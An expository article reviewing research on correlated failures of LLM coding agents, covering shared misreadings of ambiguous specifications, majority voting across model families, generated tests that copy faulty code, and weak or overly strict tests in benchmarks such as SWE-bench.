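
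Shape of Code notes that people often suggest a shared specification is an important source of shared mistakes, but that its author knows of no published study that tests the idea. The experiment with agents doesn't test it either. To test it, researchers would need to give one group of agents an ambiguous specification and another group a clarified one, keep everything else the same, and count the coincident failures in each.

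### Correlated failure on clear specifications

Different agents also fail together when the specification is clear. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They used programming contest problems partly because these have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, and they removed six that allowed several valid outputs. They also removed problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal much, which left 224.

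Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs in five languages, using three prompt styles and five attempts for each combination. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but did not include the largest frontier systems. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge-case tests, such as the largest permitted input.

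If two programs fail independently, one failing Fᵢ of T tests and the other Fⱼ, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. Two programs that each fail six of 30 tests should therefore share an average of 1.2 failures. On ordinary tests, the number of shared failures was on average 2.04 standard deviations higher than expected under independence, and the excess was statistically significant for about 66% of pairs. On edge cases, the average excess was 3.39 standard deviations.

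This prediction assumes that all tests are equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee argue that any difference in difficulty will produce more overlap than predicted. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases to limit the problem, but difficulty still varies within each group. So the overlap alone doesn't show that the programs contain the same mistake.

Researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems by hand to look for common mistakes. On one problem, many programs counted through a long process step by step instead of using a direct formula, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, programs reserved too much memory and crashed. These are programming errors that could have been avoided without clarifying the task.

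Other common mistakes were harder to recognise. One task asked whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying defect because they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the 1986 programs and found that apparently different logical errors caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult in several parts of a solution. Test results alone therefore do not reliably show whether two agents misunderstood the same thing.

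Nogueira and colleagues also measured what the overlap costs. They formed groups of programs, took a majority vote on every test, and counted a group as reliable on a problem only if its vote was right throughout. They then calculated

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members).

A value of 1 would mean that voting improved reliability as much as it would if the programs failed independently. The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. If failures had been independent, groups of five would have reached roughly 0.95.

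One argument is that contest problems are a best case for independent failures, so agents are unlikely to fail more independently on messier real software. This seems right for hard algorithms but less certain for ambiguity. An unclear description can lead agents to choose different readings, which makes their programs disagree more often. It adds correlated failures only when the agents favor the same reading.

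### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail on the same input and still give different wrong outputs. A voter may then find no majority, which at least warns the user. When programs share a misreading, their wrong outputs match and the user gets no warning. This distinction hardly matters in the 1986 experiment and its successor, because each output is either true or false and two programs that get the same one wrong must agree. Nogueira and colleagues count only whether programs pass or fail, so their results don't show how often the wrong outputs were identical.

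In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often models make the same mistake, though on multiple-choice questions instead of code. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

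When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two people answering independently would choose the same one more than a third of the time. Errors in the answer key would also raise the figure, since models that agreed on the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

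Common origins explain part of the agreement. On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often, other things being equal, and models with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Newer models might therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

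Results from October 2026 show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, because the questions and counting methods differ. All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues describe one of these as ambiguous. Others had different problems, such as referring to a document that the models had not received.

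Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, by contrast, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two findings may be compatible, because a strong model can avoid the simple failures that weaker models share, such as running out of time, and still give the same wrong answer as another strong model on the few questions that mislead both.

A model that programs well makes fewer ordinary errors, but it can still misread an ambiguous specification, because programming skill doesn't supply an intention the text leaves out. As ordinary errors become rarer, misreadings could make up a larger share of the remaining failures, though none of these studies tests that directly.

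### What mixing model families gains

Using different models does reduce correlated failure, and it does so more than changing the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues compared groups in which all the programs had something in common with groups in which it varied:

| What was the same or varied | Effectiveness of three programs: same | Effectiveness of three programs: varied | Effectiveness of five programs: same | Effectiveness of five programs: varied |
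|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Voting among programs from one model captured about a quarter of the gain that independent failures would give, and adding two more programs did not help. Mixing models raised the share to 44%. The best pair of models, the open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% in groups of three and 69% in groups of five, so it helps to choose models whose past failures differ.

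Yet no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and mixing it with GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.97. Manrique and colleagues found the same on legal questions, where a vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. They conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The average model scored about 75%, so the vote was clearly better than a model picked at random. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote does not identify which one.

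Models from different companies can still behave alike. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. In the launch interceptor experiment, 65% of failing pairs from the same harness failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of those from different harnesses. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped more by ability than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

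Eckhardt and Lee's model extends naturally to mixed groups. Let t_A(x) and t_B(x) be the shares of programs from two model families that fail on input x. One program from each family then fail together with probability

E[t_A(x)t_B(x)] = E[t_A(x)]E[t_B(x)] + Cov(t_A(x), t_B(x)).

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both families, and negative when inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, programs from the two families fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is impossible on average for two programs drawn from the same population. Results so far mostly show positive correlation.

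In the earlier specification, 10% of inputs are ambiguous. If one family misreads it 90% of the time and two others only 20% of the time, a vote with one program from each family fails on 3.28% of inputs. That is far better than the 9.72% for three programs from the first family, but worse than the 2% for a single program from either of the others. If all three families follow the same convention and misread the text 90% of the time, mixing them gains nothing.

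Changing models also leaves every agent with the same specification. Earlier N-version researchers tried varying the specification too, and Knight and Leveson describe two of their attempts. John Kelly and Avizienis gave programmers specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, and the programs still contained 21 related faults. Another team used two specifications written independently in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before programming began. This let them find and repair faults in the specifications, which voting among programs built from a single specification cannot do.

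## How tests written by agents repeat the misreading

A test with the right expected result can expose a misreading that most of the programs share, which majority voting can't. But the agent writing the test often has to work out that result using only the code or the description that the coding agent already misread.

The "maximum value" task from MBPP, where [3, "apple", 12.5, 7] should give 7, the largest integer, shows both possibilities. Suppose one agent writes the program and then the tests:

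1. The agent takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number.
2. Its program returns 12.5 for this list.
3. When the user asks for tests, the agent works out the expected result from its own program.
4. The test expects 12.5, and the program passes.

Now suppose a separate agent writes the tests and never sees the program:

1. The coding agent writes the same program as before.
2. The testing agent reads the same description and also takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number.
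3. It works out 12.5 on its own, and the program passes.

The result is the same, but hiding the code from the tester prevents only the copying.

### Expected results copied from the code

Researchers can study how tests copy mistakes from code by using ordinary bugs, where nobody disputes the right answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. A function that compares two pieces of text should treat "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in a StringBuilder, another Java type for text. A buggy version returned false because the types differed. When a language model was given the buggy version, it wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal. When it was given the corrected version in the same prompt template, it asserted that they were equal.

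Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this copying costs. They used five models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and three benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that call on many software libraries. The experiment, published in July, had four steps:

1. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the description.
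2. The researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's reference tests, kept those that gave a wrong output and discarded those that crashed.
3. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they kept the one that failed the fewest, since its fault was the hardest to find.
4. A model then wrote tests from the description alone, from the code alone or from both. The system repaired tests that didn't compile but left their expected results unchanged.

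A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The researchers also imitated a user who asks for a program and then for tests in the same conversation. Tests written this way detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the description alone.

The paper describes such differences as percentages, but they are percentage points. Going from 14% to 25% is a gain of 11 points, or about 79% in relative terms. For each model, the table gives the number of points by which tests from the description alone did better than each alternative:

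| Model | Description and code together | Tests requested after the code, same conversation | Code summarised first | Chain-of-thought | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
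| Average | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

(The averages here come from the rows above. The paper's own summary gives 11.7 for the same-conversation comparison and 13.4 for chain-of-thought.)

In the chain-of-thought version, the model reasoned about the expected behaviour before writing tests. In the self-verification version, it answered questions about its draft tests and corrected them. Neither closed the gap, probably because the model could still see the faulty program while it reasoned. When a model already had the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average.

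Konstantinou and colleagues also checked whether testing from the description works only when the description is good. For the MBPP tasks, they weakened the descriptions given to the tester in three ways, by removing details, using vaguer words, or altering the syntax and formatting. Tests from these descriptions still detected more faults than tests written with the code in view, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points respectively. Even a vague description was therefore a better source of expected results than a faulty program, which is a good reason to give coding and testing to separate agents.

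But only the tester received the weakened text. The coder wrote the faulty programs from the original descriptions, so the two never faced the same ambiguity. The researchers also removed programs that failed most of the reference tests. This made shared misreadings harder to find, because a program that follows the wrong reading throughout may fail most of those tests. Even tests written from the original descriptions missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these faults may be misreadings that the tester shared, but the study doesn't classify them.

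Many test-writing tools make copying worse because they treat the current code as correct and keep only the tests it passes. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version. A tool that keeps only passing tests would have discarded these.

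One inserted fault reversed a check in SciPy, so that a normal call to a function raised an error, and the generated test required that error. If a developer later fixed the fault, the test would fail and make the fix look like a mistake. At the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, 83% to 91% of such tests still enforced their fault. These were mechanical faults, such as a changed operator, and the model inferred what the code should do mainly from the code itself. The rates therefore show how readily tests copy existing behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how often that behaviour would be a misreading.

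### High coverage with wrong expectations

Developers often judge tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average coverage was 95% to 99% for every model, whether it wrote the tests from the description alone or after the code. Coverage doesn't depend on the expected result. A test of [3, "apple", 12.5, 7] runs the same lines whether the expected result is 12.5 or 7.

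More tests didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. Tests from the description detected more faults even though they often triggered fewer, meaning that their inputs less often made the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. This suggests that their expected results were more often correct, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't measure that directly.

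In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in programs by the same five models. They then built sets of tests that reached the highest coverage available from a large pool. Depending on the measure of coverage, these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. When the test inputs made a faulty program behave differently from the correct one, the expected results usually still failed to identify the fault.

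Coverage is a reasonable guide when a team trusts its code and wants to catch later changes, but not when an agent has just written the code and might have misread the request. Zhao and colleagues compared 11 models on 318 methods with real bugs from Java projects. They measured branch coverage, which counts how many outcomes of each decision in the code the tests exercise. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, models with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was weak when the models saw the buggy code.

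### A separate tester who reads the same description

How much a separate tester helps depends on how strongly the description favours the wrong reading. Suppose there are two readings, and the coder and the tester each choose the wrong one with probability q, independently of each other. If the test's input separates the readings, there are four possible outcomes:

| q | Both wrong: misleading pass | Code wrong, test right: fault caught | Code right, test wrong: false alarm | Both right |
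|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

The tester catches nine in ten wrong programs when q = 10% and one in ten when q = 90%. Even one in ten is better than copying, which catches none, but the tester helps least when misreadings are most common. Caught faults and false alarms are equally frequent, each with probability q(1 − q), so a failed test shows that the two agents disagree but not which of them is right.

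*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) reports a case in which the tester, GPT-5, apparently always chose the wrong reading. Instead of a task description and a program, the study used a requirement in English and a formal rule in Alloy, a language for describing objects and the relations between them. Each test is a situation that the rule must either allow (a positive test) or forbid (a negative test). For each of 43 requirements, GPT-5 wrote three positive and three negative tests from the English text and a list of the objects and relations involved, without seeing a formal rule for the requirement.

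Over three runs, GPT-5 produced 774 tests, of which 30 were invalid. Sixteen of these had faulty syntax or broke an earlier requirement. The other 14 contradicted the researchers' formal rule, and nine of those came from one requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues".

GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but Cunha and Macedo meant professors who teach a course together. Professors in this system can also be students. Suppose Ana teaches logic, and Ben, who teaches algebra, takes her course. The rule must forbid this on GPT-5's reading but allows it on the intended one, because Ana and Ben don't teach a course together. A negative test built on this case would therefore reject the correct rule.

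GPT-5 wrote only these nine negative tests for the requirement, so repeating the request twice didn't produce any that used the other reading. Cunha and Macedo report that many of their students made the same assumption. The researchers had collected 312 different wrong rules for this requirement, more than for any other in the exercise. They argue that their reading is the only reasonable one in context, because the alternative would stop professors who are also students from enrolling in any course. That is a fair inference from the other requirements, but the sentence alone can be read either way.

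No agent wrote the rules in this study, so it shows a tester sharing a misreading with people rather than with a coding agent. Such failures were also rare. Only 14 tests, or 1.8% of the total, contradicted the intended rule, and all of them came from four requirements. In another of these, all three runs took a statement that users "can" see certain advertisements to mean that they must. A high average score can hide a few requirements on which nearly every relevant test is wrong.

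A small pilot, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), examined whether models write wrong expected results more often when requirements are ambiguous. The models worked from business requirements without seeing any code, and their expected results matched the requirements more closely than they matched the software. Ambiguity ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy, but the confidence intervals were wide, so the pilot may have missed a real effect.

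Separating the agents has a clearer benefit when the tester covers behaviour that the coder forgot to test. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and test them. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. On 46 deliberately faulty versions of the services, the builder's tests caught an average of 85.1% of the faults and the second copy's caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 in the second role caught 85.1%, so changing the model added nothing, though we can't tell from one pair of models whether this reflects the change of provider or a difference in ability.

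The builder never misread the specification in these runs, and all its final programs were correct. Sion and April warn that code and tests based on the same misreading can agree and both be wrong, but their experiment contains no such case. It does contain false alarms of the kind in the table. One service's specification didn't say whether passwords could contain characters that the system can't encode. Some tests required the service to accept them and so blocked two correct programs. The disagreement drew attention to the gap in the specification, which wouldn't have happened if the tester and coder had filled it in the same way. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, similarly notes that expected results based only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong with no sign that they are.

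### Keeping the tests that agree with the code

Since many generated tests are wrong, some systems generate many programs and many tests and keep the tests that fit the programs best. ConVerTest, which Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) present in *Consistency Meets Verification*, does this without a reference solution. It asks a model for a set of test situations, has the model complete each one several times, and keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs and checks each one against the description. ConVerTest then runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group a score:

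score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

A program from the group with the highest score becomes the reference, and ConVerTest discards every test that this program fails.

Across three models and two benchmarks, the filter raised the share of valid tests from 51–77% to 84–91% and kept most of the valid ones. It is therefore good at removing scattered errors, but 9–16% of the tests it kept were still wrong.

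This filter can preserve a shared misreading and remove the evidence against it. Suppose eight of ten programs wrongly return the largest number in a list, and two correctly return the largest integer. Of ten tests, six use inputs on which the readings agree. The other four separate them, and three of those expect the largest number. The larger group passes nine tests and scores 9 × √8 ≈ 25.5, while the smaller group passes seven and scores 7 × √2 ≈ 9.9. ConVerTest would choose a program from the larger group and discard the one test that could have exposed the misreading. The chosen program would then pass every remaining test, and the mixed results that had shown something was unclear would be gone.

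Taherkhani and colleagues treat the code and the tests as independent evidence because they come from separate procedures, but the same model writes both from the same description. The researchers also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. Unclear or incomplete descriptions caused 12%, and another 28% expected behaviour nobody had requested. The researchers expect the programs to expose such tests by following the description closely. But if a program and a test fill a gap in the description with the same convention, they agree, and the program doesn't expose the test. The sample doesn't show which causes were most common among the wrong tests that survived the filter.

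### Rewriting the expected results

Another remedy keeps the tests' inputs and replaces their expected results. In September 2026, Hamidi and colleagues reported trying this on their collection of faults. They took tests whose inputs already made the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. They gave a model the input and the benchmark's description, but not the program, and asked it for the expected result. The model therefore couldn't copy from the program, and most of the work of finding a useful input was already done.

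The corrected tests caught at most 28.6% of the faults, up from 1.0% before correction, with GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median detection rate was about 7%, and the average gain was about 6.6 percentage points. These figures are for tests chosen by mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program and selects the tests that detect them.

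Some faults were missed because the original inputs didn't trigger them, rather than because the tests expected the wrong results. For GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, the inputs triggered about 77% of the faults, so the corrected tests caught a little over a third of the faults they could have caught. Oddly, detection rates didn't change at all for tests chosen by line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the procedure altering only the expected results, but detection depends on exactly those results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

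The remaining errors could be miscalculations, misunderstandings of a clear description or wrong readings of an ambiguous one, and the study doesn't separate them. Some of the faulty programs came from deliberately unclear prompts, but the tester worked from the benchmarks' own descriptions. Konstantinou and colleagues did the reverse in their check, giving the weakened text only to the tester. Neither experiment gave the coder and the tester the same unclear description, which is what happens when a user sends one vague request to a team of agents.

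## Supplied tests that pass without covering intent

When the user writes the test, its expected result follows the user's intent rather than an agent's misreading. A wrong program can still pass if every reading gives the same result for the test's input, such as a list whose largest number is an integer.

In HumanEval's task 34, a program must return the unique elements of a list in sorted order. Suppose a user forgets to mention the sorting but supplies a test in which [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] should give [-2, 4, 6]. The test is correct, but its input is already sorted, so a program that removes duplicates and keeps the original order also passes. Given [-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3], the same program returns [-2, 0, 5, 3] instead of [-2, 0, 3, 5].

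### The Intent Violation Rate

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) used this task and 48 others from HumanEval+ to measure how often code passes a correct test but violates the developer's intent. They started from a complete description of each task and deleted one or more requirements. They then wrote a stated test that a program can pass without meeting the deleted requirements, and up to three hidden tests that check those requirements.

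For each task, the Intent Violation Rate is

IVR = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail at least one hidden test) / (solutions that pass the stated test).

If five solutions pass the stated test and two of them fail a hidden test, the rate is 40%. The overall figure is the average of this rate over all tasks where at least one solution passed the stated test.

Haing and colleagues had to repair 11 of the 49 tasks before using them. In some, the stated test accidentally checked a deleted requirement, and in two, the tests were wrong. After the repairs, HumanEval+'s own solutions passed every test, so correct code can satisfy all the hidden requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 then wrote five solutions to each task from the shortened description.

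| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Average Intent Violation Rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Tasks counted | 47 | 46 |
| Tasks with no violations | 20 | 15 |
| Tasks with only violations | 25 | 27 |
| Tasks with some of each | 2 | 4 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that either model is better. The consistency among a model's solutions to the same task is more informative. On 95.7% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.3% for GPT-4.1, either every solution that passed the stated test violated the intent or none did.

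Claude Sonnet 4.6's five solutions agreed with each other on 45 of the 47 tasks, either all violating the deleted requirement or all meeting it. If violations were random slips, with each solution having an independent 54.5% chance of one, all five would agree on only about three tasks (7%). Each model evidently has a default way of doing each task, which either meets the deleted requirement or doesn't. Five samples per task are too few to show how strong that default is.

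GPT-4.1 produced only violations on 27 tasks, including all 25 on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. If the two sets were unrelated, they would have about 14 tasks in common. On most of the 25, solutions from both models failed the same hidden tests. This is some of the most direct evidence that models from different companies fill the same gap in a specification in the same wrong way, although two programs can fail the same hidden test with different outputs.

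### When the default happens to be right

On task 34, every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden test for sorting. Task 25 has almost the same hidden requirement, but all ten solutions passed its hidden test. The shortened description asks for the prime factors of an integer, and the hidden test requires them in ascending order, so that 15 gives [3, 5].

The models probably didn't infer the user's wishes any better here. The usual factorisation algorithm tries 2 as a divisor, then 3, and so on, so it produces the factors in ascending order whether or not the programmer thought about order. A low violation rate can therefore occur simply because the standard algorithm matches the user's intent.

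### Requirements that nobody could infer

Some of the hidden requirements are arbitrary. Task 88's shortened description asks for a sorted copy of a list. The full task requires ascending order if the sum of the first and last elements is odd and descending order if it is even. The stated test uses [2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5], where 2 + 5 is odd, so ordinary sorting passes. The hidden test adds a 6 to the end, which makes the sum even and reverses the expected order. Task 161 asks for a program that swaps the case of each letter, but also has a hidden requirement to reverse any text that contains no letters, so "1234" becomes "4321".

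All ten solutions to each of these tasks count as violations. No careful reader would have written anything else, so these failures reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats the tests as faulty when they don't check behaviour that the description clearly requires. If the reference solution includes behaviour that a reader couldn't know about, the description is at fault, and *TestJack* doesn't count a program as wrong for leaving it out.

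Without tasks 88 and 161, the average rates would fall only to 52.4% and 61.8%. But Haing and colleagues didn't sort the remaining tasks by whether a reader could have guessed the requirement. Even task 34 is debatable, because someone who asks for the unique elements of a list might well prefer them in their original order. The Intent Violation Rate is best understood as the share of passing code that would disappoint this particular user, regardless of who is at fault.

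The instructions also ruled out questions about the missing requirements. The models had to return only a function, with no explanation, so they couldn't even state an assumption. It is unclear whether the prompts included the stated tests. Haing and colleagues write that they did, but the published prompt template contains only the description. Two of GPT-4.1's solutions to task 34 failed the stated test, and so did all ten solutions to task 112, which would be surprising if the prompts had included the expected output.

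The study is a pilot with 49 small Python functions, and one person decided what each was intended to do. A Claude model helped draft some of the hidden tests, which may have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.6. HumanEval+ is public, so the models may have seen the full tasks in training. Any such exposure would tend to lower the violation rate, though it didn't help on task 88.

### Weak tests in real repositories

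SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, provides similar evidence from larger programs. Each task gives an agent a code repository and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or missing feature. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), which is graded using tests the agent can't see. These tests come from the project developers' original change resolving the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that OpenAI published in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

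*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three coding tools that had passed these tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then used a language model to look for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and found them for 29.6% of the patches.

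A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, or 66.2%, because the issue didn't specify the detail on which the patch and the fix differed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure in Python's own storage format. One tool's patch stopped the crash by discarding the figure's canvas, the object that draws it, so the canvas was missing when the figure was loaded again. The developers' fix kept the canvas available. Both patches met the issue's only requirement, which was to stop the crash, and both passed.

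Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to strengthen the tests. They had a language model write tests for code the existing tests didn't reach, then write plausible but wrong patches and tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 (19.78%) previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five of the 30 agents submitted patches that passed this test without converting the password to text, so the patches would fail if the password in a user's settings were a number. The issue apparently didn't mention numeric passwords, so the omission could come from misreading or carelessness. Yu and colleagues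 checked 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, but they didn't record how many of these errors came from an unclear issue.

Project maintainers apply a stricter standard than the tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches by models released up to late 2025, and would have refused to merge about half of those that passed the tests. That figure allows for noise in their decisions, since they also rejected about a third of the original human fixes. Some of their objections concerned style and code quality, so the figure is a poor measure of how often agents misread the task. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would.

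### Tests that reject valid readings

Strengthening a test can also make it reject correct programs. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, so they had to revise or remove those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the figure counts tasks with problematic tests, not valid patches that the tests rejected. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, about 15% of the total.

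The benchmark's original tests have the same fault. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One issue asked a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution with any other function name failed.
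- In 18.8%, the tests checked additional behaviour. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, so the overall rate is at least 16%.

An agent can pass such a test only by guessing the missing detail or already knowing it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A pass in these cases is evidence that the model remembered the project's history, but it doesn't show much about how the model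 would handle a new request with a similar gap.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or omit necessary requirements, while others have tests so weak that incomplete work passes.

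Sometimes the developers' code contradicts the written description. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the description of a C library function, which says that the function should return 0 when its input is the wrong type. The developers' version returns −1. All three models followed the description and wrote code to return 0, though their functions failed to compile for other reasons. A test based on the developers' code would reject code that follows the description.

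### How much strict tests distort the scores

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) extended the search for overly strict tests to whole benchmarks. It defines a task's tests as too strict if they would reject any correct fix that a competent developer might write from the description. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each task from its description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both agreed that it was too strict. On tasks with known answers, the pair identified 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

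One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return, but the test requires exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Any weaker test lets more patches through, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. There, 29% of failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and the patches the researchers inspected from these tasks were mainly incomplete fixes. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too, but the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the failed patches on flagged tasks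 were valid.

The maintainers' reviews give a lower estimate. The maintainers also examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, and maintainers can reject a patch for its style even when it resolves the issue.

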